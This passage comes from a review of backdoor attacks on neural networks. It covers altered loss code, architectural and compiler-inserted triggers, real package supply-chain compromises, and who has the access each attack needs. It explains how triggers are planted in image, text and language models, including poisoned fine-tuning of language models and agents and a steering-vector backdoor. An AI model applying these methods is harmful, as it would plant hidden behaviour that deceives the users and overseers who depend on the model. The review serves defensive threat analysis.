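where neither coefficient is negative and they add up to 1. Suppose the gradients are at right angles and have lengths 3 and 1. With coefficients of 0.5 each, a small training step would lower the first loss nine times as fast as the second. The algorithm chooses 0.1 and 0.9 instead, and both losses then fall at the same rate.

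Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared this algorithm with fixed coefficients on pictures of two-digit numbers. One trigger made the model add the digits and another made it multiply them, so a picture of 73 produced 10 or 21. With three equal, fixed coefficients, the model got 94.5% of ordinary pictures right, 94.0% of the multiplications and 93.1% of the additions. With the algorithm, the figures were 96.0%, 95.5% and 95.2%. The paper reports a gain of at least 3% on ordinary pictures, but these figures show a gain of about 1.5 points.

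Fixed coefficients therefore worked quite well, even on a task the researchers chose because they expected the algorithm to help most there. However, a blind attacker could not know in advance that equal values would be good enough.

### Hens, faces and Ed Wood

| Task | Trigger | Clean accuracy, honest | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Attacker's output on triggered inputs, honest | Attacker's output on triggered inputs, backdoored |
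|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern | 65.3% | 65.3% | 0% | 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | Nine-pixel pattern | 69.1% | 69.1% | 0% | 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | One pixel | 69.1% | 68.9% | 0% | 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | Toy Android robot | 69.1% | 68.7% | 0% | 99% |
| Counting faces | One pixel | 87.3% | 86.9% | 4% | 62% |
| Film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | 91.4% | 91.3% | 53% | 98% |

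On ImageNet, the target label was "hen". When the researchers trained the network from scratch, the attack code stayed inactive until the loss fell below 2, which saved computing time. For the toy robot, the code pasted green and yellow rectangles onto the training images. The researchers then photographed a real toy in a zoo but did not report a separate success rate for those photographs.

In the film-review test, the backdoored model was meant to rate every review that mentioned the director Ed Wood as positive. Reviewers tend to use his name as an insult. The backdoored model gave a positive rating to one unmodified review that complained that even he could have made a better film. Few of the test reviews mention Ed Wood, so the researchers must have inserted his name into most of the reviews that contained the trigger. A model without the backdoor rated 53% of these reviews as positive,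 presumably because about half of all the reviews were positive. The backdoored model rated 98% as positive, so the backdoor changed at least 45 of every 47 negative ratings.

The face-counting model normally reported how many people were in a photograph, but with one pixel switched off, it reported which of four chosen people was there, if any. This backdoor is harder to plant blindly than the others because the attack code has to identify the people in each photograph during training, either from information stored with the image or by running its own face recognition program. The attacker can't count on that information being available, and a face recognition program is a lot of code to hide.

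Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested the attack against the main types of backdoor defense available at the time and found them insufficient.

### Checking the calculations during training

Computing the second loss makes training slower and uses more memory, because the program also has to run the triggered copies through the network. A user would notice only if they knew how long training should take on their own machine and settings. Attacking only some of the batches reduces the overhead.

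Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose detecting the attack by checking the computational graph, which records every step from the input to the loss and how the steps connect. The attacker's extra loss adds branches to this graph. An expert would inspect the graph of the honest program, sign it and publish it with the code. The user's program would then compare its own graph with the signed one at every training step, since an attack that runs in only some steps can still succeed. Counting calls to the loss functions wouldn't be enough, because the attacker's code can compute a loss without calling them.

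They built a prototype of this check, which assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code and that nobody has tampered with the signed graph. The first assumption is strong, because an attacker who had taken over the whole package could remove the check. The expert would also have to inspect and sign a new graph after each legitimate change to the network or the loss, which would be tedious in projects that dozens of people update.

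### Getting the change into the victim's code

A blind attacker needs to know very little but needs the victim to run altered code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that code inspection can discover the attack, but they doubt that projects inspect code carefully enough. The three most popular GitHub repositories built on PyTorch, a machine learning framework, each contained several loss computations, and their tests checked only the shape of the loss, not its value.

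This is good evidence that automated tests would miss the attack, but a careful reviewer might notice it. Unmodified training code can compute its loss in one line, while the attacker has to add code that creates triggered inputs, computes a second loss and balances the two losses.

Studies of a related attack suggest that many reviewers wouldn't question altered loss code. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) had 14 people review code with a backdoor in the part that defines the model's structure. None raised a concern unprompted, and only one found the mechanism after a warning. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes an earlier study in which 37% of professional reviewers noticed such a change. Neither study tested altered loss code, and 14 people is a small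 sample.

A more serious objection is that an attacker whose code runs on the victim's machine could do other harm. Under the blind attack's threat model, the loss code can access the network and the current batch but not the part of the program that updates the weights. In practice, an ordinary Python package can do almost anything that the user running it can do. It could copy the training data, steal passwords or send out the finished weights, so the attacker would not need to rely on a blind attack.

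An attacker still has two reasons to prefer a backdoor. Some companies train on machines that aren't connected to the internet, so stolen data can't get out, but the finished model eventually leaves those machines with the backdoor in it. Also, even if the maintainers find and remove the malicious code, every model already trained with it keeps the backdoor.

Li and colleagues repeat the criticism of the earlier attacks. They say many organizations train on private data, on their own premises, in automated systems that only trusted administrators can access, but they give no figures for how many. The description also doesn't fit the customer in *BadNets*, who hires someone else to do the training and never runs the training code. A blind attacker could reach that customer only through the trainer.

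### What attackers did with machine learning packages

Attackers have repeatedly changed code that machine learning developers install. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site for Python software. PyTorch distributed a package of the same name from its own site, but the installer gave priority to the one on PyPI. According to PyTorch, people who installed its nightly test builds on Linux between December 25 and 30 got the attacker's version, which uploaded their login keys and other files. The stable releases weren't affected. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had cited a warning about this kind of trick from Alex Birsan, who reported in 2021 that he had used it to get into Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies.

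In December 2024, an attacker published malicious versions of Ultralytics, an AI library with almost 60 million downloads. These versions installed a cryptocurrency miner, according to Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024). PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces the first of them to the project's automated build process, where the attacker had tampered with stored files. The attacker published later versions with an old access token, without any matching activity in the project's source code. Someone who carefully reviewed every change to the source code would therefore have missed the attack.

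Two more cases followed in 2026. On March 24, an attacker put code that stole passwords and keys into two versions of LiteLLM, a package with over 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the attack to an access token that leaked through another compromised tool. In April, someone put similar code into PyTorch Lightning, and it ran as soon as a program loaded the package (Paganini, 2026, *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security*). The developers' advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), said in May that the cause was still under investigation.

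PyTorch Lightning comes closest to what a blind attacker needs, because developers use it to train models. These cases show that outsiders can get write access to such code without persuading a maintainer to accept anything. They also support the objection about other harm, since all four attackers sought something they could use or sell immediately. None of the accounts mentions an altered loss or a backdoored model.

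An altered loss would be harder to notice than these attacks, because stolen files have to leave the machine and mining takes up processor time, while an altered loss only makes training somewhat slower. The PyTorch Lightning advisory told users to replace their passwords and keys, rebuild affected systems and go back to an older version. Those steps are sensible after a theft, but they wouldn't repair a model already trained with a backdoored version.

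### Backdoors in a model's structure

The code that defines a network's layers and connections can also carry a backdoor. A user who distrusts a stranger's weights can discard them and train the same structure from scratch, which removes any backdoor in the weights. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) designed a backdoor in the structure itself that survives this retraining.

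Their trigger is a small black-and-white checkerboard in the corner of an image. The detector consists of fixed formulas with no weights to train. An early version applied this one to each pixel value p, which runs from −1 for black to 1 for white:

(e^p − 1)^10

A white pixel gives about 224, a medium gray one 0 and a black one 0.01. A similar formula with −p responds to black pixels. The improved detector multiplies the two responses within each three-by-three patch, so the product is large only where a patch contains both black and white pixels. An extra connection adds this product to the output of a later layer. The product is almost zero on most images, but when the trigger is present it is large enough to overwhelm the rest of the network.

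In one test, the victim discarded the weights and retrained the structure to recognize 12 celebrities. When the trigger was present, accuracy fell to that of random guessing, and in one example the network identified everyone as Will Smith. As expected, backdoors planted by the *BadNets* method or by setting weights by hand disappeared.

The researchers also fine-tuned a German traffic-sign network on Belgian signs. The handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one pass over the data, although handcrafted backdoors had survived fine-tuning in Hong and colleagues' own tests. The change of dataset may explain the difference.

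The attacker gives up some control in exchange for this persistence. The detector connects to every output label in the same way, so the attacker can't choose which wrong answer the network gives. The detector also needs a path that runs directly from the input to a late layer and bypasses all trainable weights. A user who inspects the network's structure can reject any design with such a path, just as they could reject Tang's module.

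Bober-Irizar and colleagues consider the attack realistic because developers often copy model definitions from open-source projects. Several slightly different versions of standard networks circulate, and a copied one may perform differently from the original. The researchers believe these differences are innocent mistakes. The differences show that developers copy such code without checking it closely, but not that anyone has exploited this habit.

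Briglia and colleagues applied the idea to models that process both images and text. When a trigger word appears, the code adds a stored list of numbers, s, to the output of one layer:

s = λ · (μ_A − μ_B)

Here μ_A is the layer's average output for prompts that contain the content the attacker wants, such as a certain brand, μ_B is the average for ordinary prompts, and λ sets the strength. This attacker can choose the effect and doesn't need training or the user's data.

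Briglia and colleagues say that earlier attacks are often impractical for such models because controlling large-scale training takes so much computing power and money. This is true of training from scratch, but a trojaning attacker only has to retrain part of a published model. The attacker they assume is a dishonest provider, or someone who tampers with the model before its release, and so still has to get the altered version to users. To show that this is realistic, they cite the LiteLLM case, in which the attacker reached users but stole passwords and keys instead of altering a model.

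### Backdoors from the compiler

Before deploying a model, developers often run it through a compiler, a program that translates it into fast code for a particular processor. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered a compiler so that it adds a trigger detector during translation. The backdoor worked every time and had no effect on clean inputs. One of its triggers is the word "and" at certain intervals in a text, a pattern that appears nowhere in Wikipedia. The backdoor isn't in the training data, the weights or the original structure, so inspecting them won't reveal it.

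Clifford and colleagues describe three ways to reach a victim. The attacker can publish a model that is already compiled, distribute a malicious compiler, or contribute code to an existing one. They concede that an attacker who publishes a compiled model could just as easily insert another kind of backdoor, though that backdoor would be easier to detect. Contributing code to a compiler, like altering the loss, depends for its success on how closely the maintainers read new code. The researchers conclude that users need to know the origin of everything that goes into a model, including the compiler and the hardware specification.

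An unmodified compiler can also produce a backdoor if the attacker has prepared the model. Compilers rearrange calculations to save time. For example, a compiler might replace ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two expressions are mathematically equal, but computers round at each step, so the results can differ slightly. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, built models that magnify these differences. They tested six models with three unmodified compilers. Before compilation, the trigger did no better than chance and four detection methods found nothing. After compilation, it worked every time, and predictions on clean inputs stayed the same.

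This attacker only has to publish a model that someone downloads and compiles, and doesn't need access to anyone's code. The user would have to test the compiled version to find the backdoor, but that version often lacks the information about the model's structure that some tests need.

The researchers also examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face and found inputs for 31 of them on which compiling the model changed its answer. They started from inputs for which the model's two highest-scoring answers were almost tied, so a tiny difference could change which one scored higher. These changes are not backdoors, because they came from rounding errors that nobody had planted.

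## Which supply chains give an attacker the access these attacks need

Reviewers disagree about how much access the earliest attacks required. Gao and colleagues group Chen and colleagues' face recognition attack with *BadNets*, as attacks by a third party who has both the training data and the model. Li and colleagues classify it as needing only partial access. This is closer to the original paper, in which the attacker adds a few photographs to the training data but can't see the rest of the data or the model.

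An attack may require less access than the attacker has. The hired trainer in *BadNets* could set every weight by hand, but poisoning the training data and making some adjustments to the training settings was enough to create the digit and stop-sign backdoors.

### What each attack needed

The table shows what the attacks needed in the published experiments. "Data" means the data the victim's model is trained on, not examples the attacker collected elsewhere, and "code" means code the victim runs.

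| Attack | Read data | Write data | Read weights | Write weights | Control training | Write code | Present the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, hired trainer | Yes | Yes | No | No | In some runs | No | Yes |
| BadNets, published model with multiplied weights | No | No | Yes | Yes | Original model only | No | Yes |
| Trojaning a downloaded model | No | No | Yes | Yes | Own copy only | No | Yes |
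| Model replacement | Own share | Own share | Yes | Through an update | Own share | On own device | Not always |
| Added module | No | No | No | Adds new ones | No | Model structure | Yes |
| Handcrafted weights | Similar examples | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Live trojan or bit flips | Similar examples | No | Yes | In memory | No | Runs own program on the victim's machine | Yes |
| Mislabeled photographs | No | A few examples | No | No | No | No | Yes |
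| Correctly labeled images | Similar examples | Images, not labels | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Poisoned web documents | No | A few hundred documents | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Weights designed to survive fine-tuning | Similar examples | No | Yes | Before release | Original model only | No | Yes |
| Altered loss code | No | No | No | No | The loss only | Yes | Not always |
| Altered structure or compiler | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

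None of these attacks needs every kind of access. An attacker who can change the weights usually doesn't need the victim's data, and poisoning the data doesn't require access to the weights. Nearly all the attacks need someone to present the trigger deliberately. The two exceptions were tested with semantic triggers, which other people supply without knowing it. A data poisoner could probably use such triggers too.

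### When someone else trains or publishes the model

In outsourced training, the trainer receives the customer's data and returns the weights, so it has nearly all the access in the table. It can poison the data, change the loss or set weights by hand. If the customer specifies the structure and checks it on delivery, the trainer can't add a module or build in a trigger detector. But a customer who hires the trainer for its expertise would probably let it choose the structure, which makes those attacks possible again. Outsiders would have to break into the trainer's machines or get altered code into the libraries it uses. Gao and colleagues point out that customers who outsource training are also the least able to defend themselves, because they do so for lack of expertise or computing power.

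Someone who downloads a model and uses it unchanged gives the publisher similar power. The publisher can train a backdoored model, trojan someone else's or attach a module, since the user accepts whatever structure comes with the file. The user does no training, so an attacker can't alter the user's training data or loss code, but may have altered an honest publisher's earlier. An outsider who wants to replace an honest publisher's file has to break in or take over an abandoned account name.

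*Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) tests this case with Jev models, which applications can download and use to make decisions. The attacker publishes a model whose fine-tuning data was poisoned to create a backdoor. In experiments on a model called NanoJev, the attack success rate ranged from 76% to 100%, depending on the trigger, the training method and the share of poisoned data. One real Jev model on Hugging Face was downloaded over 900 times in a month, though that doesn't show how many applications relied on it.

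If the user fine-tunes the downloaded model, the publisher loses control of it on release. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) assumes an attacker who can't influence whether the user later changes the weights or monitors the model. Such a publisher can still plant a backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning, but can't force a chosen answer that doesn't exist in the user's new task. An attack that relies on frozen layers also fails if the user trains them. To change the user's own training, the publisher would need a break-in or access to the code.

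Whoever supplies the fine-tuning data could also be an attacker. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) considers both kinds of supplier for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In one test, 40 poisoned fine-tuning examples had no effect. With 80, the backdoor worked about 1% of the time, and the success rate rose rapidly as more were added.

### When the developer does the training

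A company that trains from scratch on its own trusted data has ruled out most of the attacks in the table, because it uses no weights, web pages or updates from strangers. If it uses open-source code, the people who write that code can still alter the loss, the model's structure or the compiler, provided the change gets past whoever reviews it. All the other attacks, including *BadNets* and trojaning, would require a break-in or a dishonest employee.

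Even data that a company collects itself is not always trustworthy. *Malice in Agentland* also considers an attacker who tampers with the environment where a developer records an agent's actions for later training. If that environment includes public web pages, for example, strangers write some of what the agent sees.

Training on web data gives access to far more people. Anyone who can publish a page, edit Wikipedia or buy an expired domain can control a little of the data without breaking in. Altering other people's pages or the developer's stored copy requires a break-in. Control over a little of the data is enough for data poisoning but not for any attack that edits weights.

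An outsider who does not control the labels can still use the image-scaling attack that Gao and colleagues describe. The attacker alters a large picture of a sheep so that a wolf appears when software shrinks it to the size the network accepts. A person who sees the large picture labels it "sheep", so the network trains on a wolf labeled "sheep". In the same way, an attacker can hide an image that contains a trigger inside an ordinary picture of the target class.

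In federated learning, each participant can read the shared weights and send an update, which is all that model replacement requires. An attacker who wants to control many participants, such as phones, has to buy them or break into them. A participant can't read other people's data or edit the server's copy of the model directly, and if the server limits the size of updates, one participant can no longer overwrite the model in a single round.

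Even within federated learning, an attacker's access depends on its role. In vertical federated learning, the participants hold different information about the same people, as a bank and a shop might. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) concludes that no existing backdoor attack is practical there, because all of them rely on knowledge of the task that the attacker can't get. It adds that this doesn't mean such systems are already well protected.

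### Two positions about different victims

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov object that the early attacks need access a realistic attacker wouldn't have, and Li and colleagues call such threats "unlikely in many common ML use-case scenarios". They assume the victim is a company that trains its own models on private data. They are largely right in that case, because the attacker would have to break in first.

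The opposite position assumes a dishonest supplier. *BadNets*, subtitled "Identifying Vulnerabilities in the Machine Learning Model Supply Chain", considers victims who pay for training or download models. These victims chose the attacker as their supplier, so it makes little sense to ask how the attacker got access to their models. This position is also correct, but it doesn't show that a company with no such supplier is at risk.

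Some later papers make the two positions harder to tell apart. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) says an attacker could realistically poison the training pipeline, for example through large-scale data collection, cloud training services or outsourced training. A hired trainer can do far more than someone whose web page ends up in a dataset.

The opposite mistake is to judge every attack by what an outsider could do. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defenses, found that the vast majority tested only attacks in which the attacker controls the labels, and it describes attacks with correct labels as more realistic. That criticism is fair when the attacker contributes images to someone else's dataset, but an attacker hired to train the model can change any label.

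What remains in dispute is how common each kind of victim is, and whether anyone with access would want to use it this way.

### What practitioners say outsiders can reach

The best evidence on how common each case is comes from a survey in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023). Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked with AI in industry answered at least part of an anonymous questionnaire. About half had models in production. The researchers asked whether anyone outside the company could access the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs.

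| What participants reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Third parties can access the training data | 6.6% |
| Third parties can access the training data and submit inputs | 4.7% |
| Third parties can access the model itself | 7.7% |
| Third parties can submit inputs | 39.5% |
| They fine-tune models from third parties | 48.1% |
| They use no third-party models | 24.3% |
| They use open-source code | 88.8% |

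Grosse and colleagues treat the 4.7%, about 13 people, as the share that fits the usual backdoor threat model, in which the attacker writes training data and later presents the trigger. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could be between roughly 3% and 8%. The researchers recruited through personal contacts, social media and online AI communities, and most of the participants' companies had their headquarters in Europe or North America.

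The figure supports the view that outsiders rarely have direct access to training data, but we can't infer much from it about suppliers. Nearly half of the participants fine-tune other people's models, and an attacker could pass them a backdoor through those models without access to their data. Even more use open-source code, though a stranger can't necessarily get a malicious change into the libraries they use.

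Counting only direct access to training data understates what outsiders can do, because they could also poison public data before a company collects it. Of the participants who said third parties couldn't access their training data, at least 42% got some of that data from public sources, and about 17% got more than half of it there. Grosse and colleagues don't know what quality checks the companies ran on the public data. Companies with more experience of AI tended to use less of it.

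The survey also compared these answers with 32 papers on backdoors. In 20 of them, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, which Grosse and colleagues consider more than most attackers could manage. If anything, the comparison understates the problem, because it counts all public data as alterable and an attacker would rarely control all of it. But the criticism doesn't apply to data poisoning in general, because a few dozen photographs or 250 documents have been enough in other experiments.

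It's also unclear how far the figures apply to the models that backdoor researchers usually attack. About half of the participants worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 numbers, comparable to the 784 pixels of a *BadNets* digit, and few used large photograph collections like ImageNet. The survey excluded people who said they only used services such as ChatGPT.

Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the answers depend on what the participants knew, so real exposure may be higher. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites two earlier interview studies that make this a serious concern. In one, covering 28 organizations, most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. In the other, with 72 interviewees, practitioners had little awareness of security and privacy threats. *Machine Learning Security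 in Industry* (2022) recorded that some participants judged a threat relevant or irrelevant because someone else was responsible for it, but a company that leaves security to its suppliers has no protection if one of them is dishonest.

### What an attacker would gain

Someone with the necessary access may have no reason to use it. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no real incident involving adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

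They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which could not confidently classify about 9,000 web pages in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers closely examined a small number of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

This evidence is about people who try to fool a finished model. It doesn't cover backdoors, which might never appear in an incident database anyway. Apruzzese and colleagues are cautious even about their own question, and their conference slides end with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

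Their economic argument does apply to backdoors. An attacker will choose the way to reach a goal that takes the least money and work, but researchers seldom estimate either. Of 88 papers on attacks and defenses in machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's work. The trojaning paper is typical in that it gives the computing time to the minute but not the effort of getting people to use the altered model.

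The argument is strongest against attacks that begin with a break-in, because the attacker must first get in and could then steal data or money directly. It is weaker against a supplier, who already has access. But a supplier has easier options too. A dishonest trainer could sell the customer's data, and a dishonest publisher could put malicious code in the model file, as attackers on download sites have done. A backdoor makes more sense when the attacker wants the model to make one particular wrong decision later and wants it to look like an ordinary mistake.

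*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) applies a similar test to published examples of "real-world" attacks, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems. The test is whether the attack would have achieved what a real attacker wants, and the paper separates out cases where academics attacked a system without malice. A real attacker would have little motive to use the stop-sign backdoor in *BadNets*, since a person who only wanted to cause a crash could remove the sign.

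### Getting the trigger to the model

An attacker who has planted a backdoor still has to get an input containing the trigger to the model. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of participants said outsiders couldn't submit inputs to their model at all. Some of these models may still process things that outsiders produce, such as emails or objects in front of a camera, so a trigger could still reach them.

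Where outsiders can submit inputs, a backdoor has an advantage over adversarial examples because one triggered input can be enough. Grosse and colleagues compared attacks that find adversarial examples by querying a model. Two needed fewer than 100 queries, and nine needed more. About 16% of the participants allowed fewer than 100 queries.

The attacker also has to know where the model is used. A hired trainer knows its customer and may know what the model is for. A publisher usually can't tell which companies have downloaded a model, and someone who poisons web pages may not know which developers use them. Either could try the trigger on many services, but that would increase the risk of discovery.

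Even a submitted trigger may not reach the model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection system, where inputs pass through several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. Few inputs reach the deep learning at the bottom, and the final decision is delayed and draws on several layers. An attacker might be unable to tell whether the backdoor failed or another part of the system blocked the input.

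An attacker who uses a physical trigger also doesn't control the camera. Gao and colleagues mention backdoors that respond to a range of patterns in different positions, so the trigger doesn't need exact placement. An attacker who could poison the training data might use ordinary glasses as the trigger, while one who could only edit the weights might have to wear a computed patch of colored noise, which a guard could notice.
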